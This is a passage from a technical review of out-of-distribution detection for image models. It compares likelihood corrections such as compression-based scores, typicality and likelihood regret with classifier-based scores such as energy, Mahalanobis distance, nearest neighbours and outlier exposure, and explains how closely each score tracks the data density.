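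In a more controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues averaged the pixels in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at each step, although none of these images resembled its training data.

Their score removes the effect by subtraction:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension, which is the file size in bits divided by the number of colour values. Subtracting L(x) from the model's bits per dimension gives S. For example, a familiar photograph that takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 in the compressed file would score −1.5. A house number that takes 2.4 under the model and 3 in the file would score −0.6. The higher score means the house number is rated as more foreign, even though its likelihood is also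 higher.

The score S amounts to a density ratio. A compressor that stores an image in n bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so S compares the model with the distribution implied by the compressor. The only setting to tune on OOD examples is the choice of compressor. But the score assumes that the compressor encodes OOD inputs well relative to the model.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 on plain squares. Gains were smaller and less consistent on photographs more similar to CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.526 to 0.535 on CIFAR-100 but fell from 0.642 to 0.589 on TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the familiar group. Under Glow, even new CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not foreign, reached 0.618 with this score. Part of the 0.736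 for CIFAR-100 may therefore arise only because the model had not trained on those images.

Later tests exposed several failures:

- **Noise under a VAE.** Xiao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.032 for random noise, which the raw likelihood detected perfectly. Their VAE spends 5.98 bits per value on noise, while no lossless compressor can average less than 8, so S is about −2 and the noise looks very familiar. Glow spends 9.38 bits on it and avoids the problem.
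- **The compressor.** With a VAE trained on clothing, digits scored 0.946 when Xiao and colleagues used PNG and 0.553 when they used JPEG 2000.
- **Faces.** In the table above, the correction makes both CelebA results worse. Kim and Yoon, with a different flow, measured 0.800 on CelebA against SVHN where Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.077, so even the direction of the effect depends on the model.

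### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed their own score for VAEs. Likelihood regret is the amount by which the lower bound on the log-likelihood improves when one tailors the encoder's proposal of hidden values to a single input:

regret(x) = max over q of bound(x, q) − bound(x, encoder's q).

The method first computes the VAE's lower bound on the input's log-likelihood. It then holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the approximate posterior (or the whole encoder) by gradient steps that raise the bound for this input. The increase in the bound is the regret, and a high regret marks the input as out-of-distribution. Retraining a whole model on one input could raise the likelihood of almost any input, but the VAE's small set of latent variables limits how far the bound can rise.

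The bound equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence between the proposal and the correct distribution of hidden values. Both bounds contain the same log p(x), so subtracting one from the other cancels it, and regret measures only how much worse the encoder's proposal is than the best available one. In the earlier VAE example, where the encoder's variance was 1 instead of 0.5, the regret is 0.153 at x = 2. If the encoder makes the same error everywhere, the regret is also 0.153 at x = 10, about seven standard deviations from the mean. Regret can therefore detect foreign inputs only if the encoder's proposals are worse for them than for familiar inputs.

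This often holds for the image datasets. The AUROC rose from 0.201 to 0.988 for digits under a VAE trained on clothing, and from 0.193 to 0.875 for house numbers under one trained on CIFAR-10. It reached only 0.714 on faces and 0.691 on the scene photographs of the LSUN dataset. Subtracting the PNG size did slightly better on house numbers, at 0.912, and does not require running an optimisation for every input.

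### Testing for unusual likelihoods

If OOD images can have likelihoods that are too high, a monitor can flag likelihoods that are either too high or too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, based such a test on the typical set. The score for a batch of M inputs is the absolute difference between the batch's average −log p(x) and the model's entropy. They first estimated the entropy from samples drawn from the model, but using the average −log p(x) over the training data gave markedly better detection. The threshold is a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the scores of many size-M batches drawn from held-out ID data, so setting it requires no OOD examples.

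The batch matters because averaging shrinks random variation. If log-likelihoods follow a Gaussian, and foreign inputs have the same spread but an average one standard deviation higher, then at a false-alarm rate of 1% the test catches about 6% of single foreign inputs but about 99% of foreign batches of 25. In use, however, foreign inputs often arrive one at a time among familiar ones. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) object that the test treats a batch as wholly familiar or wholly foreign, and that it performs noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to one.

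The typicality row in the table is for single images. Typicality improves on the raw likelihood for house numbers, but CelebA scores below 0.5 under the CIFAR-10 model. The two datasets' likelihoods overlap, and the faces' likelihoods are more concentrated, so the faces tend to be closer to the average CIFAR-10 likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images are. Nalisnick and colleagues had anticipated this case. Given a large enough batch, their test reliably detects a foreign distribution unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. This is likely with CIFAR-10 because its likelihoods vary so widely. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled its test images with house numbers, the images with the highest and lowest likelihoods were both from CIFAR-10, and the typicality score ranked simple CIFAR-10 images as the most foreign.

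### Several statistics at once

Two inputs can have the same likelihood for different reasons. In a normalizing flow, a log-likelihood of −7,000 could be the sum of −4,300 for the transformed image and −2,700 for the stretching correction, or of −6,000 and −1,000. Morningstar and colleagues therefore look at several statistics. They compute each statistic T_j on the training data, fit a one-dimensional kernel density q_j to its values, and score a new input by

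S(x) = −Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x)).

The density of states method treats an input as foreign if the values of its statistics are rare, whether high or low. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value. For flows, the usual statistics are the log-likelihood and its two components. The method requires no OOD examples or labels, but someone has to choose statistics that take rare values on foreign inputs.

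Adding up the terms treats the statistics as independent, but they cannot be independent in a flow because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues offer a variant that does not assume independence. It fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together.

In the later comparison, the kernel version usually improves only slightly on typicality, and it fails on the same pair, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. It does better on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted by, for example, blur, snow or sensor noise. Across 19 kinds of corruption, Bomatter and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.59 for raw likelihood, 0.69 for typicality and 0.78 for density of states.

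### Looking for leftover structure

An accurate model should explain everything predictable about a familiar input and leave only noise. Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, test the remainder for patterns. An autoregressive model predicts each value x_t from the earlier ones, and the scaled error is

R_t = (x_t − predicted mean) / (standard deviation of the prediction errors for value t).

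For familiar inputs, these residuals should be uncorrelated. The Box–Pierce statistic, which comes from the analysis of time series, measures how far they are from that:

Q = d × Σ_l ρ_l².

Here d is the number of values and ρ_l is the correlation between residuals that are l positions apart. A large Q indicates an out-of-distribution input. For example, if 3,072 residuals alternate between 1 and −1, their squares average exactly 1, so a test of their distance from the origin would not flag them. But neighbouring residuals have a correlation of −1, so Q for l = 1 is 3,072, whereas independent noise would give about 1.

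Wang and colleagues also ran the test with a linear model, equivalent to a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. When they trained this model on CIFAR-10, its raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers, so the failure does not require a deep network. The residual test on the same model reached 0.95. This is encouraging for the test, but if linear correlations between pixels can separate the datasets, a high score on these datasets does not show that a detector responds to what a picture depicts.

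The residual test assumes that OOD inputs leave correlated errors. For images, Wang and colleagues counted only vertical correlations, because others added mostly noise. That choice relies on prior knowledge of images instead of OOD examples. The test's results still depended on the model. With models trained on TinyImageNet, the AUROC on house numbers was only 0.62 for a deep autoregressive model, compared with 0.99 for a linear one.

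Bomatter and colleagues apply a similar idea to flow-matching models. They run the flow backwards from the input x to its starting point z in the noise. If x is familiar and the model is accurate, the D coordinates of z should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so even one image supplies thousands of observations. Two statistics check this:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted coordinates z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with the normal curve: A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) × [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D₊₁₋ᵢ₎))].
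- The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation of the power spectrum of z, which records the strength of each spatial frequency, by its mean. It is about 1 for independent noise and higher if the coordinates form a pattern.

The software ranks each of the two statistics against its values on held-out ID inputs and uses the higher rank as the score. It needs no OOD examples, and computing the statistics takes far less time than running the flow.

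The test works only if the flow's mapping to noise leaves the structure of a foreign image visible in z, and an accurate density does not guarantee that. For example, adding a random rotation of z as the flow's final step would not change any image's likelihood, because rotation preserves the standard Gaussian and all volumes. But it would scramble the patterns in z, and the test would lose most of its power.

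This also explains its main failure. Patches of plain background remain visible in z even for CIFAR-10's own images, so the test flags some of those images. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the network's design. Their test's average AUROC on the corrupted photographs was 0.85, but only 0.60 for changes in contrast and 0.64 for fog.

### Ensembles and local dimension

Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed in 2018 to train several density models and penalise disagreement between them. Their score, which borrows the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion from statistics, is

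mean over models of log pₖ(x) − variance over models of log pₖ(x),

and a low value marks a foreign input. It assumes that separately trained models disagree more about foreign inputs. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models for each dataset and did not find this. The variances for familiar and foreign images largely overlapped, and the score stayed below 0.5 on three of the six pairs. Nalisnick and colleagues had already objected that nobody had given a rigorous reason why it should work.

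The formula also subtracts a variance, which is in squared units, from a mean, which is not, so the relative size of the two terms depends on the unit. If five models give an image an average log-likelihood of −7,000 nats with a standard deviation of 20, the variance penalty is 400. In bits per dimension, the average is −3.29 and the penalty is 0.00009, which is too small to matter.

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) combine the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the model's images can vary around a given point. As Bomatter and colleagues explain it, an image may have a high density but lie in a region so thin that it holds almost no probability. Suppose the density in a region is a million times that of a familiar region, but the region is only a tenth as wide in each of ten directions. Its volume is then 10⁻¹⁰ times that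 of the familiar region, and its probability is 10⁻⁴ times as large. The correction flags inputs with a low likelihood, and also those with a high likelihood but a low local intrinsic dimension.

It assumes that familiar images do not share this combination. A photograph of an airplane against an empty sky might share it, so the plain CIFAR-10 pictures that mislead the typicality test could cause false alarms here too. Estimating the dimension in a flow also requires constructing the full Jacobian matrix. This is feasible for Glow, but Bomatter and colleagues consider it too much computation to be practical for modern flow-matching models.

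### The path between data and noise

Diffusion and flow-matching models move an input through many intermediate states, and the likelihood compresses this path into one number. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) instead measure how quickly the path changes and how sharply it bends. They expect even out-of-distribution images to end up as ordinary noise, so only the path can distinguish them. In their experiments with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the result depended on how they matched the image sizes. Enlarging the smaller images gave an AUROC of 0.999, and shrinking the larger ones gave 0.502. The high score apparently came from detecting the blur that enlargement causes.

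Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the fact that flow-matching training encourages straight paths. Their first measure is

straight-line distance from noise to data / length of the path.

One measure divides the straight-line distance between a path's start and end by the path's length. A path that goes 3 units east and 4 north is 7 units long and ends 5 units from its start, so its ratio is 0.71. A second measure averages the cosine of the angle between that straight line and the direction from the start to each point along the path. Both measures equal 1 for a straight path and should be lower for out-of-distribution inputs.

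They tested the measures on mispronounced speech sounds in recordings of 78 children, using a speech-synthesis model. On their own, both measures were close to chance, at 0.525 and 0.516. The measures were useful only as relative scores, which compare the same measure under two conditions, such as different contextual information. The relative cosine reached 0.738 and the relative likelihood 0.668. A method based on speech recognition reached 0.915.

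Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep a whole list of measurements. They add noise to the input at several levels σᵢ, let a diffusion model remove it, and compare the noisy image with the result:

s(x) = all values of d_m(x_σᵢ, D_σᵢ(x_σᵢ)).

D_σ is the denoiser, and each d_m is a measure of difference, for example in pixel values, texture or frequencies. An isolation forest, fitted only to ID lists, scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest. The average AUROC was 0.826 for CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.842 of a distance computed from a classifier's features. For ImageNet it was 0.740, above the 0.653 of the best classifier-based score.

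Jaziri and colleagues care more about identifying the kind of shift, since an operator may want to discard a corrupted image but retrain on a new class. They prove that two different foreign distributions can produce identical values of any ordinary single-number score. When a small network received the full list, it named the foreign dataset correctly in 62% of cases for ImageNet, compared with 34% when it received the outputs of ten standard detectors. For CIFAR-10 the two results were nearly equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%. The network trains on labelled OOD examples, so it can recognise only the kinds of shift in those examples. The method also works only if the chosen measures respond to the shifts that matter, and it requires many denoising passes per input.

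### Adding noise to suspicious inputs

Kim and Yoon's experiment with noisy house numbers suggests another repair, which is to add noise to foreign images before scoring them. A monitor does not know which images are foreign, however, so it needs some other signal to decide how much noise to add. Kim and Yoon take that signal from a classifier trained on ImageNet:

1. Store the classifier's features for every training image.
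2. For a new input, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ).
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image, and raise an alarm if it is low.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives 0.16. The AUROC for a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.026 to 0.992 on house numbers and from 0.635 to 0.983 on faces. It was above 0.92 on all ten dataset pairs.

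The similarity λ alone does as well or slightly better on nearly all of these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.995 on house numbers and 0.989 on faces. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim to improve on it. When they replaced the image entirely with Gaussian noise whose strength depended on λ, the AUROC on house numbers was still 0.994. The flow's likelihood falls as the noise grows stronger, so in this test the flow mostly converts λ into another number. The repair depends on the classifier's features already separating familiar from foreign images.

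To test whether the flow contributes anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. With house numbers as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign set, the random numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.759, and the full method gave 0.816. They take the gain as evidence that the likelihood helps when similarity is a weak signal. But the raw likelihood already scores 0.997 on this pair without any added noise, so correcting it with a weak similarity signal made detection much worse.

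## Which other scores amount to density estimates?

Kim and Yoon's repair succeeded almost entirely because it used a classifier's features. Many monitors drop the density model and compute a score from the classifier alone. Järve and colleagues call several of these scores proxy density estimators, because an input far from the training data in feature space probably lies in a region of low density.

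A score is exactly equivalent to a density estimate if it always rises as the density falls. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this condition is also necessary, since two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives an example that clearly shows how the scores differ. Two equally common classes follow Gaussians with means −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1. The input 2 is the centre of a class, 0 lies halfway between the classes, and 6 lies far outside both.

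| Score (higher = more foreign) | x = 2 | x = 0 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log density | 1.61 | 2.92 | 9.61 |
| Energy, linear classifier | −2.00 | 1.31 | −10.00 |
| Energy, Gaussian classifier | 0.00 | 1.31 | 8.00 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Denoising error, divided by σ² | 0.001 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 − highest class probability | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Only the Gaussian energy and the Mahalanobis distance put the three inputs in the same order as the density.

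### Energy

Logits are the numbers that a classifier passes to the softmax function, one per class. For logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the score

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Grathwohl and colleagues had already shown how to derive a density from this formula. If exp(fₖ(x)) / Z is the joint density of input x and class k, then summing over the classes gives p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, so ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by this density. Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probabilities.

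However, one can read any classifier this way, whether or not the resulting p(x) resembles the data. Suppose a two-class network outputs the logits (5, 1). The class probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, and the energy is −5.02. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves the energy to −15.02. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in both cases. One could add a different amount for every input, and so give the energy any values, without changing the predictions.

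Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of ID data because it raises the logit of the correct class. A short calculation partly supports them. If a small training step of size η acts directly on the logits of a two-class network, the energy changes by −η(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the correct class. The energy therefore falls for examples the network already classifies correctly and rises for those it misclassifies. This result applies only to the training examples and does not limit the energy of other inputs.

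The linear classifier in the table has logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which give the correct class probabilities everywhere. But its energy keeps falling as x moves away from 0 in either direction, so the most remote inputs look the most familiar. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* that a linear logit measures how far an input lies from a flat boundary, whereas the density of a Gaussian class depends on the distance from the class centre. In a deep network, the last linear layer receives learned features instead of x, so the energy can still detect out-of-distribution inputs if they produce small features.

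Grathwohl and colleagues remove the ambiguity with extra training. They split the joint log-likelihood into two terms,

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

and train on both. The first term is ordinary classification. Under the second, lowering the energy of one input by 10 multiplies its density by about 22,000 relative to all others, and the training penalises this if the data do not justify it. Only a constant added for every input at once still has no effect, because Z absorbs it. The cost in accuracy was small, at 92.9% on CIFAR-10 against 93.6% for the same network without the extra term, but the sampling that the second term requires makes training less stable. The resulting density is also only as good as the fit. Elflein found that energy-based models trained on the data density did not inherently beat other density models at OOD detection on most datasets.

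Morteza and Li make an assumption instead. They suppose that the classes are equally common and that the features z of each class k follow a Gaussian with its own mean μₖ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. They then replace the logits with

fₖ = −½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

and the negative energy equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. For unequal classes, one weights each exponential by the class's share of the data. Morteza and Li compute the means and Σ directly from the training features, which matters because classification training could not find them. In the example, means of −4 and 4 with a variance of 2 would give the same class probabilities as the true means of −2 and 2 with a variance of 1.

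Real features are not quite normally distributed within each class, as the assumption requires. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied a standard test of normality to the features of each class, and the test rejected normality. With thousands of examples, such a test can reject even a small departure, so the result doesn't show how much the ranking suffers. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) starts from the Gaussian mixture, trains a second energy function to correct it, and uses the sum of the two energies as the score.

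### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the same class means and shared covariance but looks only at the closest class:

M(z) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

The log-density of class k is a constant minus half of its squared distance, and with a shared Σ the constant is the same for every class. The score M(z) therefore ranks inputs exactly by their highest class density. (The complete method also alters the input slightly and combines the distances from several layers, so its final score no longer has this simple reading.)

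The density of the whole mixture includes every class, not just the nearest, so it can rank inputs that lie between classes differently from the Mahalanobis score. Suppose two equally weighted classes have means −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The input 0 is 1 unit from both means, and the input 1.9 is 0.9 units from the nearer one, so 0 is more out-of-distribution by the Mahalanobis score. But 1.9 is more out-of-distribution by the mixture density, which is 0.136 there and 0.242 at 0, where both classes contribute equally.

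Such reversals are rare when there are many features. With K equally common classes, the mixture density is at most the highest class density and at least 1/K of it, so the two scores can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' highest class densities are within a factor of K of each other. For 100 classes, that is a difference of at most 9.2 in squared distance. If 512 features were Gaussian, the squared distance from an input to its own class centre would average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so a difference of 9.2 would be small. This fits Morteza and Li's results for CIFAR-100, where the two scores had average FPR95s of 57.01% and 57.03%.

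Differences in class size cause larger disagreements between the distance and the density. An input at the centre of any class has a distance of zero, but if the class makes up only 1% of the data, its contribution to the density is multiplied by 0.01. An operator who wants rare classes accepted may therefore prefer the distance.

The equivalence also fails if each class has its own covariance. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out, one then needs the full log-density, including its volume term. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 10. An input 1.5 standard deviations from the first centre has a class density of 0.130, while an input 1 standard deviation from the second has a class density of 0.024, although its distance is smaller. Researchers often share one covariance across classes anyway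 because they have too little data to estimate one per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class over 512 features would have no inverse.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption. They divide each feature vector by its length and score an input by the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour among the n training vectors, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A short derivation connects r to the density:

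1. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume V rᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1.
2. If the density hardly changes within the ball around z, the ball holds a probability of about p(z) × V rᵈ.
3. The share of training vectors in the ball, k/n, estimates the same probability.

Equating the two gives

p(z) ≈ k / (n V rᵈ).

In 512 dimensions, increasing the radius r by 1% divides the density estimate by 1.01⁵¹², or about 163. (Sun and colleagues' feature vectors all have the same length, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, and the factor is about 162.) This doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, because for fixed k and n a larger r always gives a lower estimate. A monitor can therefore threshold r without computing the density. To get the probability that an input is ID, the derivation in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in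 the Open world* (2023) also requires a density for OOD inputs.

Whether r ranks inputs by their true density depends on step 2. In the earlier example of 50,000 examples in 500 dimensions, a new input was about 22 units from the centre of the data but about 28 units from its nearest neighbour. A ball that large covers regions of very different density, and the estimate averages over them. Sun and colleagues found that the method needs compact features of equal length, and that plain neighbour distances on a standard classifier's features perform poorly.

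Small classes are a more common problem. If a class has 30 training examples and k is 50, the 50th nearest neighbour must belong to another class, so every member looks out-of-distribution, however tightly the class clusters. Dividing each feature vector by its length also discards the length as information, so a vector and a copy scaled up a hundred times get the same score.

Both distances describe the density of features, so they can miss an out-of-distribution input whose features resemble those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A better density model of the same features would not have helped much.

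### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network trained to encode an input and then reconstruct it. The score is the size of the error, ‖r(x) − x‖, where r(x) is the reconstruction. According to *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), the error should ideally be low at the training examples and high almost everywhere else.

For denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove noise from their input, Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the error measures. If the noise is Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ, the best possible reconstruction is approximately

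r(x) ≈ x + σ² × ∂log p(x)/∂x.

The network moves the input slightly towards higher density, by an amount proportional to the steepness of the log-density. Alain and Bengio note that this contradicts an older interpretation of reconstruction error as an energy. To compare the log-densities of two inputs, one would have to add up the small moves along a path between them.

Steepness and density give the same ranking for a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, because the slope grows steadily with distance from the centre. With two classes, the rankings can differ. In the table, the slope is zero at x = 0, the lowest point between the classes, so the error is also zero. At x = 3, the density is more than twice as high, but the error is about σ². *Representation Learning* (2012) mentions this ambiguity, which arises because the slope is zero at the low points of the density as well as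 at its peaks.

Grathwohl and colleagues propose the steepness of the log-density as an OOD score for their energy-based model. They reason that the slope should be steep at an input that has high density but lies outside the typical set. The earlier Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates is a counterexample, because the slope is zero at the origin, where density is highest, and about 55 at a typical sample.

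Diffusion models have a closer connection to the likelihood. They turn an input z into a noisy version αz + σε and predict the noise ε as ε̂. The reconstruction differs from z by (σ/α)(ε − ε̂), so at any noise level the reconstruction error is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. The squared noise error, averaged over all noise levels with suitable weights, is the main term of the model's lower bound on the log-likelihood, but the error at a single level gives no such bound. Järve and colleagues tested a score that uses only the noisiest level and compares the errors under the classifier's most likely classes, so it is closer to a class probability than to a density.

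Despite these results, a network may still reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs well. An unrestricted autoencoder can copy its input, which makes the error zero everywhere, and Alain and Bengio note that training without a regulariser may produce this. Even when training adds a little noise, the ideal reconstruction is nearly a copy, and all the information about the density is in a small correction that a real network may get wrong far from its training data.

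A narrow middle layer prevents an autoencoder from copying every input perfectly, but the autoencoder can still accurately reconstruct inputs that are unusual along some directions. If the training data are spread along a horizontal line with a standard deviation of 1, a linear autoencoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate reconstructs the point (100, 0) perfectly, although the density along the line is 10²¹⁷¹ times lower there than at the centre. With images, a network can also learn general methods that work on unfamiliar subjects, as Kirichenko and colleagues' flows did when they filled in hidden pixels.

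### Highest class probability

The oldest of these scores for neural classifiers is also the least like a density. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k is

p(k | x) = πₖ p(x | k) / p(x),

where πₖ is the class's share of the data. The density p(x) is in the denominator, so the score divides out how well the input fits the data as a whole and keeps only how the classes compare. Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about where the input came from.

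The density and the highest class probability agree in special cases. In the example, they rise together between x = 0 and x = 2, so the highest class probability works as a score if every foreign input lies between the classes. Beyond the centres, the density falls while the highest class probability keeps rising. At x = 6 the density is almost zero, but the classifier is practically certain because the input is much closer to one class than to the other. The score can also make the opposite error and flag ID inputs as foreign when they are ambiguous by nature, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

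Liu and colleagues connect this score to the energy:

log maxₖ p(k | x) = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ(x).

Adding 10 to every logit lowers the first term by 10 and raises the second by 10. The class probability is therefore unaffected by arbitrary shifts that change the energy, but it also loses any useful information in the overall size of the logits. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number both receive probabilities of about 1, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The in-distribution photograph correctly has the lower energy here, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

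### Classifiers trained on outliers

If examples of foreign inputs are available, one can train a classifier to tell them from ID data. Let p(x) be the density of the ID data, q(x) that of the auxiliary outliers, and π the share of ID examples in training. If the classifier gives x a probability s of being ID, the expected loss at x is

−π p(x) log s − (1 − π) q(x) log(1 − s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives π p(x) / s = (1 − π) q(x) / (1 − s), and therefore

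s(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × q(x)/p(x)).

This is one minus the earlier formula for the probability that an input is OOD, so an ideal classifier ranks inputs exactly by the density ratio without modelling either density. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that this holds only in the limit, and that a real classifier may approach that limit arbitrarily slowly.

If the outliers are uniform noise, q is constant and s(x) ranks inputs by p(x) alone. A density monitor for photographs therefore has the same target ranking as a classifier trained to distinguish photographs from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as one reason image densities have performed poorly, since one would not expect such a classifier to learn much about other kinds of photograph. If the outliers are not uniform noise, the ranking by s(x) is the best possible only when the foreign inputs encountered in deployment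 also follow q.

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, has no separate output for outliers. It trains an ordinary classifier with K classes to give every outlier a probability of 1/K for each class, and the monitor then relies on the highest class probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived what this estimates. Among training inputs at x, a share s(x) come with real labels and the rest with a uniform target, so the best prediction is the average of the two. Writing c(x) for the highest class probability among ID inputs at x, the monitor's familiarity score is

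s(x) × (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K.

The outlier exposure score combines the density ratio with the classifier's certainty about the label. With ten classes, an input with s = 0.9 and c = 0.5 scores 0.46, and an input with s = 0.6 and c = 0.95 scores 0.61. The second ranks higher, although the first has the higher density ratio. An ID input that fits all ten classes equally well scores 0.1 regardless of s, the same as an input that is certainly an outlier.

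This departure from the ratio can help when the training outliers poorly represent the foreign data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several methods on CIFAR-10 in the same way, using a large collection of web photographs as outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign set, a separate ID-or-outlier classifier had an FPR95 of 84%, worse than the 60% of a plain classifier trained without outliers, while outlier exposure reached 54%. Across all the foreign sets, outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 15.2%, and a network that learned both tasks together, with the score s(x) × c(x), averaged 16.0%. They conclude that these methods mostly combine the same two quantities and that no formula was consistently best.

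The same analysis applies to the energy score when one fine-tunes it on outliers. Liu and colleagues penalise ID inputs whose energy is above a margin m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher margin m_out. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal energy is then

E(x) = m_out − s(x) × (m_out − m_in).

For example, with margins of −20 and −5, an input with s = 0.9 gets an energy of −18.5. Fine-tuning fixes the arbitrary shift in the logits, but it turns the energy into an estimate of a density ratio, so the energy can no longer be read as −log p(x).

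### One-class methods

A monitor with a fixed threshold λ only has to determine whether the density p(x) is at least λ, which doesn't require estimating the density at every point. Morteza and Li take this thresholding rule as their ideal detector. The set of inputs where p(x) ≥ λ is called a level set, and one-class methods try to learn its boundary directly from ID data.

The one-class support vector machine, mentioned earlier, scores familiarity by

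f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ,

where K is a bump around each training example, the weights aᵢ sum to one, and the monitor raises an alarm when f(x) is negative. A setting ν between 0 and 1 limits the share of training examples outside the boundary and caps each weight at 1/(νN) for N examples. At ν = 1 every weight must equal 1/N, so with Gaussian bumps the sum is proportional to an ordinary kernel density estimate and ranks inputs in the same way. At small ν, most weights are usually zero and the examples near the boundary determine its shape.

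Away from the boundary, the score does not have to follow the density. For data from N(0, 1), the level set containing 95% of the probability is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Any function that is positive inside this interval and negative outside it flags the right points when thresholded at zero, even if it scores 1.5 above 0, where the density is higher. Its AUROC can still be poor, because AUROC depends on every threshold.

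Other one-class methods enclose the training data in a sphere and score an input by its distance from the centre. This recovers a level set if the density depends only on that distance and decreases with it. In the example with two classes, the level set that holds 90% of the probability consists of two separate intervals, and a single sphere around both also accepts the gap between them. Deep versions train a network to produce features that place the training data close to the centre. Without further restrictions, the network can do this by mapping every input to the centre, which makes every score zero.

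| Score | Quantity estimated | Ranks inputs as a density would if | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Unnormalised log-density, with the sign reversed | Training also fits p(x), or the logits come from a correct Gaussian model | Adding a number to all logits changes the energy but no prediction |
| Mahalanobis distance | Highest class density of the features | The classes are Gaussian with one covariance (exact for the highest class density, close for the mixture) | Classes with different spreads; inputs between classes |
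| Nearest-neighbour distance | Density of the features near the input | k is fixed and the density is nearly constant within the radius | Classes with fewer than k examples |
| Reconstruction error | Steepness of the log-density, for small-noise denoising | Steepness rises as density falls, as in a round Gaussian | Valleys between classes; networks that copy any input |
| Highest class probability | Certainty about the label | Foreign inputs lie only between the classes | Remote inputs on one class's side |
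| ID-or-outlier classifier | Ratio of ID density to outlier density | The outliers are uniform | Foreign inputs unlike the outliers |
| Outlier exposure | Density ratio combined with certainty about the label | The outliers are uniform and label certainty is the same for all inputs | Ambiguous ID inputs |
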